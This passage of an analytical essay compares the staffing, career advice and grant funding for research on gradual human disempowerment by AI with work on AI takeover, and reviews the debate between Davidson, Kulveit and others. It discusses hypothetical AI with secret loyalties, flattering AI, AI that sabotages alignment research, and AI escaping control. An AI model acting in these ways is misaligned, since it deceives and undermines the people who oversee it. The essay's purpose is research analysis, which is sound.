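| Loss of control to power-seeking AI | First of three "nearly tied" problems | About 1,000 on alignment and control |
| AI-enabled concentration of power | Second of the three | Tens |
| Gradual disempowerment | Emerging problem, below the top three | None given |

The third of the nearly tied problems is engineered pandemics. The order was the same on the 80,000 Hours website in March 2026, when the organisation described the field of AI-enabled power grabs as having "only a handful of people" in it.

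80,000 Hours ranks gradual disempowerment lower, but says that the right person could do even more good by helping to pioneer an emerging problem than by joining a top one. It also calls the name a bit of a misnomer, because the process could happen quite fast. The lower ranking seems to reflect doubt about whether the problem is real and whether anyone can solve it. 80,000 Hours labels its profile of the problem "exploratory", and its reasons for doubt largely match forum readers' objections to the paper, for example that capable AI may help people solve the problem by default.

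The practical advice differs more than the ranking does. For work on takeover, 80,000 Hours can describe a career like Neel Nanda's. He was a maths undergraduate when its advisers introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships, and he now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. For gradual disempowerment, the profile mainly advises more research on what the problem is, and suggests that philosophers, historians, economists, sociologists and political scientists may be particularly useful. It also recommends a career in AI policy, to be ready if researchers later find solutions. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it did not yet have well-developed career advice for all of the newer problems.

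A reader looking for a job would reasonably choose the first path, even if they found the two risks equally worrying. An established field has employers, mentors and a recognised set of skills, which attract more people, who then create more jobs. 80,000 Hours adds to this by putting more work into advice on its top problems than on those lower down. The ranking may still be right, but the number of people in each field depends partly on which field came first.

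### Gradual concerns under the name of power concentration

The promotion of power concentration in 2025 may mean that gradual concerns have entered the mainstream under another name, and there is some evidence for this. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post on the EA Forum, presents the organisation's profile as an interim overview of a risk that people do not yet understand well. One open question is how much the risk depends on power grabs, on gradual disempowerment, and on the "intelligence curse" that Drago and Laine describe. The last two are gradual-failure accounts, so someone who takes a job on power concentration could spend their time on the same questions as Kulveit and colleagues.

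The advice has a different emphasis, however. The main example that 80,000 Hours gave in June 2025 was "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve the public while working for whoever trained it. Detecting secret loyalties would make a coup harder but would do little against gradual disempowerment, in which people can lose influence even when AI systems openly follow their instructions. Research on how a state might remain answerable to citizens whose taxes and labour it no longer needs would help with both. The overlap depends on which kind of work people in the new field do, and nobody has published a breakdown.

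Three of the five shared agendas among the 19 have the tag for fair processes that do not concentrate power. If that tag makes an agenda count as power concentration, and power concentration counts as gradual failure, the range for the gradual share narrows from 5–32 per cent to 21–32 per cent. If power concentration counts as takeover instead, the range becomes 5–16 per cent. The tags are the reviewers' best guesses about what an agenda could achieve, so these figures depend more on the reviewers' opinions than the original count did.

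How power concentration is classified affects the staffing estimates much less than the 80,000 Hours ranking. If 50 people work on power concentration and all of them count towards gradual failure, along with all 65 people at the top of the range for multi-agent work, gradual failure has 115 people against about 1,000 on alignment and control, or roughly a tenth of the combined total. In the 80,000 Hours ranking, counting power concentration as gradual failure means that one of the top three problems is a takeover risk and one is gradual. If it counts as takeover instead, both of the AI problems in the top three are takeover risks, and gradual failure appears only among the emerging problems.

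## How much grant money goes to each?

No large funder of AI safety publishes how much it spends on takeover accounts and how much on gradual-failure ones. The clearest figure for gradual failure is the roughly $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026 for the research group that led the paper on gradual disempowerment. That was 2.5 per cent of the money in the fund's main round. Counting related grants generously raises the share to about 9 per cent. It reaches 62 per cent only if work against concentrated power counts as gradual-failure work and the grants are sorted by the fund's own categories, which don't describe them accurately.

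### Where the money comes from

Manifund profiles 13 funders in a digest last updated on 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. Its public database lists 232 grants for 2025, worth $409 million in total. Of these, 189 came from a fund for transformative AI and 43 from a fund for opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risk. It plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and some are Manifund's best guesses.

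| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation that gives mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's money | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with British and Swedish branches | not given | 100 |
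| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant round that started in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | | 32 | 93 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. If the forecasts are right, the total will more than triple in 2026 and Coefficient's share will fall to about 54 per cent. The totals include a little money twice where it passes between funders.

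The funders are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the other $34 million. Moskovitz also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that if Coefficient stopped funding its grantees, many could not find another funder to cover most of their budget. Coefficient's view of which risks are catastrophic therefore matters more than any other funder's.

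Coefficient's public records haven't kept up with its growing AI spending. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed another $352 million, but in mid-October its database showed a total of only $287 million for 2026 across the two funds. Anyone searching the database for work on gradual failure would therefore miss much of the year's money.

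### What Coefficient Giving asks for

None of the 13 profiles breaks grants down by type of catastrophe. The next best guide is what funders ask for in their calls for proposals, and none of Coefficient's three main calls since the start of 2025 mentions gradual failure by name.

The technical call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published when the foundation was still called Open Philanthropy, cites the risk that misaligned AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and hurt people as a result. That leaves out much of gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on misaligned AI. But a call for machine-learning research was unlikely to attract historians or economists, so it is weak evidence of how worried the foundation was about slower risks.

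The governance call is a better test because it covered the subjects where one would expect to find gradual-failure work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited work in six areas:

- technical tools for governing AI
- government policy
- the policies of AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, which includes research into how an AI catastrophe might happen

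A study of gradual disempowerment would fit the last area easily. But Coefficient's two examples of catastrophe were deliberate misuse and loss of control of powerful autonomous systems. It excluded governance work that was unlikely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risk, so an applicant who wanted to study the political effects of falling wages would first have had to argue that those effects could end in catastrophe. The applicant could have cited Kulveit and colleagues, who make that argument at length.

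The size of the grants was probably a bigger obstacle. Coefficient usually starts a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it asked people with smaller projects to try other funders first. It also preferred researchers with a track record who worked at or with established institutions. In 2025 Raymond Douglas proposed studying how the British aristocracy lost power, among other projects, and one historian working on that might need less than $200,000 a year. Coefficient added that familiarity with the outlook behind its AI grants would probably help an applicant, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Most people who write gradual-failure accounts know that outlook well, but the advice could put off a labour economist who had never heard of AI safety.

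Coefficient closed the governance call on 25 January 2026 and shifted staff time towards finding important gaps itself. Since then, funding for work on gradual failure has depended more on whether its staff see a gap there.

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, on 9 September 2026. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. These sums are large enough to create an institute to study gradual failure. *Build something important* introduces a list of initiatives that Coefficient's grantmakers want to fund, and founders can propose others.

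Two of Tailwind's rules could affect whether a gradual-failure proposal succeeds. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that it automatically filters out proposals not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal titled "preventing gradual disempowerment" should pass, but one about keeping governments dependent on their citizens might not, even if the work were identical. Coefficient also says it is especially keen to hear from certain kinds of people, including machine-learning researchers, engineers who have built secure systems, auditors and experienced founders. It mentions strong communicators and people with a record of spotting talent too, so a social scientist could qualify, but most of these backgrounds are very different from those of the philosophers, historians and economists whom 80,000 Hours thinks could help with gradual disempowerment.

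Coefficient Giving describes its aim more broadly in *About Project Tailwind*, which compares the institutions the foundation wants to those that make aviation, medicine and finance safer, such as accident investigators, drug-trial regulators and deposit insurers. These bodies deal with ordinary failures as well as sudden disasters. An organisation that tracked how much influence people still had over their economy and government would fit the comparison well.

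A lack of funded projects doesn't show that Coefficient turned any down. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a member of its staff wrote that most of the activities they would like to see have no significant project, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Their examples were policy work in neglected countries, better specifications for how models should behave, and computer security. Gradual failure may also lack promising applications, given the modest response to Douglas's project list.

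### Calls that come closer to gradual failure

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, listed twelve priority areas, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for six to 18 months. Manifund's digest includes no call dedicated to gradual disempowerment.

Several funders include something close to it in a wider call:

- The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, asked for research on how people can keep control and "stay empowered" as they delegate more to AI. This was one of three topics in Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability*, itself one part of a call that closed on 31 October 2026. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000.
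- The GTR AI Safety Fund lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour among six topics. Its founder has committed €50 million over three to seven years. An equal split, which the fund has not promised, would give each topic between €1.2 million and €2.8 million a year.
- The Transformative AI Fund, which expects to give about $4 million in 2026, includes the governance of society after AGI in its remit. By 1 November it had published no grants.
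- Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three partners offered up to $10 million for research on safety among many interacting AI systems. They had not announced any winners by 1 November.

The Foresight topic is the closest match to gradual failure, and it has the smallest grants. The GTR topic may have less to do with gradual failure than it sounds, because it would also cover research on whether chatbots harm children's social skills, which has little to do with who controls the economy. The Schmidt call is about as close to gradual failure as the "Multi-agent first" agendas in the *Shallow review*.

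Alongside its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* presents enhanced human intelligence as a way for people to keep pace with AI economically. Keeping people useful to institutions would directly address the cause of gradual disempowerment, but it is unclear whether biology can improve as fast as software. The organisers expected to announce the grants by the end of November 2026.

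Some relevant money comes from programmes outside AI safety, which a count of safety grants would miss. *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice from Arizona State University, describes a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10 million to $30 million on global health in a world transformed by AI. Its topics include policies to help low- and middle-income countries adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a programme on AI's economic effects. Neither programme is about catastrophe, so neither counts as gradual-failure work if grants are sorted by stated purpose. But mass replacement of workers is the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' account, and economists who study that step may be more likely to find money in programmes like these than in an AI safety fund.

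### Grants to the group behind *Gradual Disempowerment*

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant it recommends. Most are for some form of "general support". One 2026 grant, about $315,000 for Apollo Research, is for work on "AI scheming and governance". No 2026 entry mentions gradual disempowerment. Based on stated purposes alone, the minimum gradual-failure funding in the round is zero, though general support grants may have funded some.

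That standard is too strict to be useful, because it would exclude almost all takeover work too. A better lower bound is the funding for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which led the paper. For comparison, the table includes the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*.

| Round | ACS | AI Futures Project | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.71 million (2.1%) | $2.04 million (5.9%) | $34.33 million |
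| 2026 | $1.58 million (2.5%) | $1.31 million (2.1%) | $63.13 million |

The amounts include matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Excluding these pledges, ACS received $400,000 in 2025 and about $1.35 million in 2026.

In the second round, the group behind the best-known gradual-failure paper received more grant money than the AI Futures Project, which wrote the most detailed takeover scenario and had received more in the first. The gradual-failure group's 2026 total was among the ten largest in the round. Moskovitz paid for $622,000 of it and none of the AI Futures Project's grant. These figures are some evidence against the view that funders ignore people who write about gradual failure. But two organisations over two years can't establish a trend, and a grant's size depends partly on how much the applicant asked for and what other donors had already given.

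The ACS figure is a rough lower bound that could be too high or too low. It counts everything the group does as gradual-failure work, though a general-support grant can pay for other research. It also leaves out any grants from Coefficient Giving, Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced in August 2026. The paper has authors at several institutions, and some of their other employers may have received money for related research. For instance, the fund's 2025 list includes $101,000 for a language-processing group at the University of Toronto, where David Duvenaud works, but nothing on the list connects that grant with him or the paper.

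The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably favours gradual-failure work more than most funders do. Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web story, co-founded it and sits on the board of the company that runs its grant rounds. Its 2025 evaluators included Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed *Gradual Disempowerment* warmly that February, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had proposed the accumulative hypothesis. Other funders may therefore give less than 2.5 per cent to such work.

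A rough estimate from staff numbers supports that caution. If 50 people work on gradual disempowerment (the upper end of "a few dozen") and each costs an assumed $200,000 a year, the total is $10 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Twice as many people would make it about 1 per cent. Universities pay some of them, so the share of grant money could be lower.

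Some single grants for takeover work are much larger than that. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which developed AI control, the clearest of the takeover agendas. At about $35 million a year, that is 22 times the ACS total for 2026. Part of the gap is because experiments on large models cost more. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for an alignment organisation called Resolution, is harder to classify because better alignment might help with either risk. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is also harder to classify. Epoch is adding programmes on the economics of AI, which could produce some of the measures Kulveit and colleagues asked for.

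### Why 62 per cent is too high

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round seems to offer an upper bound, since two of its three evaluator tracks are about people keeping their power. Each evaluator estimates how much good further money would do for each applicant, and the donor decides how far to trust each evaluator. Software then calculates the grants. There is also a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, and its recommendations are based on the average of everyone's estimates.

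| Source of recommendation | Expected | Recommended | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $31.22 million | 49% |
| Main Track | $10–20 million | $13.49 million | 21% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | $10.40 million | 16% |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $8.02 million | 13% |

The Freedom and Fairness tracks together come to $39.24 million, or 62 per cent. This is an upper bound on gradual-failure funding only if both tracks are about the slow erosion of human influence and their money goes to people working on it.

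The published aims of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks mostly address the danger that some people or organisations gain too much power over others, which is a power-concentration account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. The Freedom Track was for work that protects free speech, other liberties such as privacy and private property, and the sovereignty of self-governing territories. The Fairness Track was for work to give most of the world's people more say over AI, resist monopolies, prevent abuses of power that come from discrimination, and widen representation in AI governance. Neither track's aims mention economies or states that stop needing people.

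One objective overlaps with gradual-failure accounts. The organisers want to protect free speech in a way that considers whether anyone will hear it, and Kulveit and colleagues' paper describes a culture in which machine-made content drowns out human voices as one route to disempowerment. The organisers also worry that AI will let people who already have an advantage make it permanent, which could take decades. Some work on either track might therefore count as gradual, but the aims alone don't show how much.

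The grantees are an even worse match. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators recommended $1.56 million for MIRI, more than for any other applicant, and $361,000 for the AI Futures Project. MIRI's researchers are among the firmest believers in takeover. ACS got $689,000 of its $706,000 from the same track, but this was only about 5 per cent of what the Freedom evaluators recommended. The Fairness evaluators, one of whom was Kasirzadeh, recommended nothing for ACS, perhaps because they expected others to fund it.

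The tracks are groups of evaluators, and any of them could assess any eligible application. Applications that asked for the Freedom Track alone received $1.11 million in 2025, while its evaluators recommended $13.99 million in total. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* acknowledges that evaluators crossed the boundaries so often that the tracks became less meaningful. Freedom and Fairness together accounted for 46 per cent of that round and 62 per cent of the 2026 round. The rise may only mean that the donors gave those evaluators' opinions more weight, rather than that concern about the loss of human influence grew.

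Sorting by recipient gives a more believable ceiling. Besides ACS, eight organisations in the 2026 round have names or calls for proposals that suggest an interest in how people and institutions will fare alongside AI:

- Effective Institutions Project
- Foresight Institute
- AI & Democracy Foundation
- Institute for Family Studies
- Civic Machines Lab at the Technical University of Munich
- Meaning Alignment Institute
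- Humans in Control
- Windfall Trust

With ACS, they received $5.9 million, or about 9 per cent of the round. An organisation's name is a weak guide to what it does, and this count is probably too high because it treats all the work of all nine as gradual-failure work. The largest sum, $2.19 million, went to the Effective Institutions Project, and without it the share drops to 6 per cent. Another person might choose different small grantees, but none of the smallest six received more than 0.6 per cent of the round, so the total would not change much.

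| What counts as gradual-failure funding | Share of the 2026 main round |
|---|---|
| Grants whose stated purpose is gradual disempowerment | 0% |
| Grants to ACS | 2.5% |
| Grants to ACS and the eight organisations above | 9% |
| Everything from the Freedom and Fairness evaluators | 62% |

The bounding method requires adding every grant that might help with either risk, which would produce a ceiling above 62 per cent. Most of the round is general support for AI safety organisations, so the result would be as uninformative as the 82 per cent ceiling for research agendas.

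The estimate of the gradual share of this round depends most on how power concentration is classified. If it counts as takeover, a reasonable range is 2.5 to 9 per cent, well short of the 36 per cent target derived from the 2020 survey. If it counts as gradual failure, the upper end of the range is higher, and the round might not fall well short of the target. Finding out how much higher would require reading the applications.

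## Is the difference a considered judgement about the risks?

Giving gradual failure less attention is reasonable if it is less likely than a takeover, or if people can safely deal with it later. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research group Forethought, argues both points in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He liked much of the paper, including its point that anti-human cultures become more dangerous once nobody needs people to be productive. But he doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important risk of its own, and sees it as a useful way to think about misaligned AI and power concentration.

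Davidson had not heard a gradual-failure account that doesn't involve misaligned AI, leaves every human powerless, and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup. He guessed that universal disempowerment in a world that had solved alignment was ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He didn't derive the figure, so its reliability depends on his arguments about the economy, the state and culture. One of the paper's co-authors objected that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. That is the right test for whether anyone should study a risk, but how many people should study it depends on how likely it is compared with other risks.

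### Who would own the machines

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as they lose their wages. Davidson accepts that wages would disappear, but notes that the income would then go to the machines' owners, who are human by default. If AI systems earned wages, competition among workers that anyone can copy might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give it to people. Wealth would become very concentrated, but people would still own it.

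In the comments, Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it sounds, because property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Another co-author answered that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit added that people may not control money collected in their name. English kings once had a large say in customs revenue and could spend it, but the present king has little say over what His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects.

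These replies show how exposed ordinary people would be, but they contain less about the owners. The second co-author pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI. A commenter answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much, so the rules would help the few humans with access. That outcome is the power concentration Davidson predicted.

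*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal reason not to rely on growth or institutions. In its model, institutions can protect people only while

AI's dependence on humans + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources humans need

Growth may shrink the share that humans need, but an AI that doesn't care about them still has no reason to provide it. An AI that can outbid people for land and energy can even leave them worse off than before AI existed. Since the model assumes an uncaring AI, it seems to support Davidson's view that misalignment causes the harm. But the same inequality could also apply to a state or company that runs on obedient AI and no longer needs its citizens or workers, the case that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

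### Whether the people in charge would lose control too

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if alignment were solved. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He asks why they would compete so hard, or accept such extreme cultural change, that they lost power.

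Kulveit answered that people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. A government's AI would probably be loyal to the state as an institution, and officials would end up approving decisions they hadn't made. Making it loyal to a president instead would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aim of protecting its people. Kulveit's examples show that institutions can escape their leaders' control, but not that leaders with a faithful superhuman adviser would let this happen.

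His example of powerless British monarchs also drew an objection from a commenter, who thought the history looked more like a few violent takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI's execution was a warning to later kings. The commenter allowed that ideas had also played a part, since aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire and some came to agree with them. AI writers might likewise persuade people to give up power. The commenter still had some hope, because groups that favour humans might hold people's attention even if they funded only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content.

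Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued for Davidson's conclusion in the comments on the post announcing Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He thought shareholders, board members and officials would keep power by looking after their own interests. A co-author of the paper replied with a model of two competing groups. One lets its AI seek power without limits, and the other insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives each week, the group with the unrestricted AI wins and its humans lose control.

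Greenblatt questioned why only one group could survive, then said he thought the disagreement depended on whether staying in charge requires a single sacrifice or a continuing one. For example, suppose two groups start with equal resources and one loses 10 per cent of its resources, once, by being cautious. Its share of the total falls from 50 to 47 per cent and stays there. If it instead falls another 10 per cent behind its rival every year, its share is 26 per cent after ten years and 4 per cent after thirty.

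Greenblatt expected a cost of the first kind. The co-author expected a continuing one, because checking that an AI is trustworthy is expensive and people who skip the checks will get ahead. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, which a co-author posted about a year after the paper, makes the same argument. It compares AI to a button that pays $1 million per press but has a 1 per cent chance each time of destroying the world. If a hundred people each press it once, the world has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving, although each person took only a small risk.

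If caution remains more expensive, companies might know how to align AI and still sell AI that is less well aligned. Davidson would call that misalignment, while the co-author would blame competition, so part of the dispute is about words. Kulveit said that his account does not require misalignment, if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Davidson thought that if AI were aligned in this sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

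### Davidson's attempt to argue the other side

Davidson then tried to build the best case for the account he had criticised. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that have some aims of their own but don't seek power. People who let their AI spend some resources on its own aims do better than those who refuse. To justify what they are doing, they come to believe that AI deserves its share and that nobody needs to worry about what happens in 20 years. They also prefer AI that doesn't tell them otherwise. Eventually, anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use superintelligent AI that takes more than 99 per cent of the value.

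Davidson answered the objection that powerful people would stop this by arguing that there would be hundreds of them, that none would expect to die, and that their ideologies would deny any real loss. Countries might also be unable to verify one another's AI. A country would need its own AI to inspect the code and training data of a rival's system, but the rival would have no reason to let in an AI that it had not verified.

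He concluded that the threat was coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. Radical cultural change often happens because an older generation dies, and he didn't expect that to happen this time. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, and that a society that talks constantly to AI has in effect experienced mass immigration.

Davidson also considered the harder case, in which researchers have solved alignment. Customers might still prefer flattering AI, companies might persuade themselves that their products were honest, and people might treat warnings as political attacks. Those who wanted the truth could keep their own wealth, but it might be less than 1 per cent of the total. He again found the argument more convincing than he had expected. He still didn't rate the danger highly, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can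 check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to answers they can't check.

The exercise weakens the case for treating "ten times less likely" as a judgement on gradual failure as a whole. Davidson's estimate covers only cases in which alignment is solved, but his first story is a gradual-failure account that involves misaligned AI. Anyone who uses the estimate to set the gradual share has to add a probability for the partly misaligned version, which he didn't give.

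### Institutions that rely on one another

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how people answer the argument of the original *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. If he says that automation will weaken workers, they reply that the state will redistribute income. If he says that the state will need its citizens less, they reply that culture and democracy will restrain it. He thinks each answer is reasonable alone but overlooks the paper's point that these institutions are likely to weaken together.

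*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, gives an answer of this kind. It proposes a legal structure for AI agents called the A-corp, and considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It suggests taxing AI and giving the money to people who lose their jobs. For other kinds of disempowerment it relies on politics, and argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep the vote, but they expect governments to take less notice of it.

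The number of safeguards matters less if they share a weakness. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 per cent, but if one cause produces all of them, it is 20 per cent.

Davidson asked in return why the three systems wouldn't help keep one another on course, if they reinforce one another and currently serve people fairly well. The co-author who replied thought the reinforcement could easily go the other way, and worried most about people coming to believe that they should hand power to AI as fast as possible. Davidson accepted that competition could spread such beliefs even while people remained wealthy. Neither had evidence about which effect would be stronger.

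### Whether people would notice and resist

One researcher at Forethought was less convinced than some colleagues that this work is a priority, because people would probably foresee the bad cases and act, especially with help from advanced AI. The researcher also thought the likelier outcomes might be alien but not bad, and steering history away from the bad ones looked particularly hard.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, and of Kasirzadeh, feedback loops only ever make things worse and people are mostly passive. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers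 it threatens are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. His main prediction is that the future will branch, with disempowerment on some paths and a backlash, regulation or open conflict on others.

This is a strong objection to the claim that humans would lose control smoothly and worldwide, but a weaker one to the claim that they would lose control at all. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. They also revolted when employers still needed workers, so they are a poor guide to a time when a strike costs an employer nothing. He adds that a failed uprising could strengthen whoever is in power, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. Public resistance could also stop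 AI development before a takeover, so his argument may make both kinds of catastrophe less likely without much changing their relative probability.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud accepted that good advice from AI is the biggest reason for hope, but doubted it would be enough. People could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it arguably made things worse. Everyone in a growing company can watch it become more bureaucratic without being able to stop it. He also expected governments to keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave citizens with restricted versions. A government that bans AI from helping terrorists might also stop it from helping people organise a very effective protest.

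Greenblatt thought that powerful people, at least, would ask AI whether they were about to lose control, and would act on the answer. Kulveit imagined an AI that confirms the danger and recommends sweeping reform of the government. It then says it can't help because AI overseers loyal to the state are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. His example is more convincing for ordinary citizens than for heads of government, who could presumably get an adviser without those limits.

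### Whether the work can wait

Davidson's most practical argument is about timing. By the time people can see an AI takeover or a coup coming, it may be too late, and whoever is behind it will be fighting back. Gradual disempowerment happens in the open, so researchers will understand it better once it begins, and they will have more capable AI to help. Everyone will also have more reason to fix the problem as it gets worse.

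A reader of the original announcement reached a similar conclusion, arguing that because the AI safety community is tiny, it should work on problems that the rest of the world will never get a chance to work on. If an AI turned on people suddenly, most would find out too late, but everyone would live through a slow decline. The reader therefore thought that only 1 to 10 per cent of the community should study gradual disempowerment, but accepted that early work is better than late work, while noting that this is also true of work on poverty and world peace.

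Kulveit replies that the superintelligent AI that people are waiting for will come from institutions that gradual disempowerment has already changed. A powerful company or government will probably build it, after years of using weaker AI that made people less important within it, so it is unlikely to be any one person's faithful assistant. Expecting it to serve each person means assuming that individuals have already gained much of the power that states and companies now hold. Kulveit takes the case for waiting seriously, and agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if no sudden loss of control happens first.

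The case for waiting also depends on the slow process staying slow, and Duvenaud doesn't expect it to. He thinks the most likely course is a period of erosion, in which much of the military becomes automated and people lose touch with the state, followed by a coup or another quick seizure of power. The co-author's later post likewise argues that competition could drive both gradual disempowerment and reckless AI development until an AI escapes control. On either path, people would have to act before the sudden event, just as they would with an ordinary takeover. That makes work on gradual failure more valuable, since it would also protect against takeovers.

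The study of chatbot use by Sharma and colleagues covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic, Claude's influence in areas such as emotions and major life decisions is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That suggests little harm to most users so far, though the company was assessing its own product. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so people who work without AI could come under pressure well before full automation.

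Some of the work would lose value if it started late. For example, Douglas's proposed indicators of human influence would need measurements from before the decline to compare with later ones. Collecting such data costs little, so even someone who accepts Davidson's argument could support it now.

### When a strange future is a bad one

Davidson also questioned whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since humans are selfish and often incompetent, and well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger and visiting scholar at Forethought, went further in a September 2026 podcast, arguing that giving AI the most important decisions is the most likely route to a great future and that fixing today's human values in place would be a catastrophe. The podcast covered elected AI representatives and gradual disempowerment as possible ways to hand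 over those decisions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of survivors as existential only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. This test is useful because people delegate decisions all the time, and can usually change the rules or take the decisions back. By this test, a prosperous society that can never change course is a catastrophe, but a society with AI politicians whom voters can remove is not, however alien it is. The test will not persuade someone who thinks AI should govern permanently because it governs better. That disagreement is about values, so better forecasts would not resolve it.

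### What evidence would settle the rest

If AI goes from assisting researchers to surpassing everyone within months, institutions will have little time to drift, and a takeover is more likely to come first. Slower progress makes gradual failure more likely, but it also gives people time to respond, which Davidson is counting on. The best evidence would be how much AI speeds up its own development, and how much of the economy runs without people before AI surpasses them at everything.

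Davidson suspects that partial alignment is unstable. Millions of AI researchers thinking over 100 times faster than humans would work on alignment for years while society drifted. If they were well enough aligned, each generation would improve the next, but if they were badly misaligned, they would sabotage the work and the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He accepts that AI might also do poor alignment work without hiding it, but thinks people would probably notice. Researchers could test his view by tracking whether alignment failures shrink from one model to the next as AI does more of the research. They would need separate tests for failures that are hard to measure, which are the subject of Christiano's 2019 account.

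Companies could measure the strength of competition by comparing AI products that keep a person in charge with ones that don't, and checking whether the gap in price and speed closes or widens over several generations. A lasting gap would support the co-authors' view, and a closing one would support Greenblatt's.

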